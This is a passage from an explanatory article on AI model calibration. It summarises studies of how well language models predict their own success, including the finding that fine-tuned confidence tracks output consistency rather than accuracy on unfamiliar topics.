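The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than either small model scored. The best and worst models' success rates differed by 31 points, but their average predictions differed by only about 9.

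On a harder set of tasks, all three models predicted lower success rates, but their actual rates fell further. On one of these tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were not always this far off. On another task, it predicted an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

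*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It tested five model configurations on three datasets, with nine ways of scoring a model's evaluation of its own answers. Larger models were more accurate, but their confidence ranked answers only about as well as smaller models' did, and the most accurate model never had the best ranking. This is compatible with Shen's calibration results, because a model can rank its answers well while being overconfident in all of them. The two studies' results still differ on how well small models rank their answers, possibly because the studies obtained confidence in different ways.

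Nearly constant confidence also occurs in the largest models. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models judged which answers a teenager had written. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5.2. Three other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more confident when wrong than when right. For Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12.

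A frontier model did better at ranking open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it settled. The selection probably exaggerated the overconfidence, because the problems with the highest estimates are more likely to be ones where the model overestimated its chances.

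### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If a model's untrained confidence is a poor guide, training the model on its own results might improve that confidence, much as a regression model learns sigma from its errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried this with ten open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without writing out their reasoning. The study measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option.

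The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of each model to predict that accuracy before answering, using entirely different topics for training and testing. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 on average afterward. Part of the difference could come from the change of format, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as numbers, while the trained predictions came from a small added output layer.

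Training produced a mixture of two signals. One followed accuracy, and the other followed *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model's probabilities concentrate on one option, right or wrong. For M options it is

consistency = 1 − H/log M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

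The predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency on arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics. On medicine, where the test topics were less similar, they correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The medical predictions were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer.

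Yax and colleagues also tested every trained model on all the datasets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions tended to track accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as the questions got further from the training data. Predictions also began to track consistency earlier in training than accuracy. The findings cover only models small enough to run on a single graphics processor and questions they answered without reasoning.

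The pattern resembles what happens to regression models on unfamiliar inputs. Past errors are a useful guide near the cases where they were measured, but further away a model may have only internal signals, such as disagreement within an ensemble. Output consistency has the same weakness as agreement among Young's eight networks, because a model can be consistently wrong.

Repeated sampling measures consistency more directly, and its results are also mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared how often a model repeated its answer with whether its most common answer was correct. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark but never exceeded 0.6. In one comparison, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.
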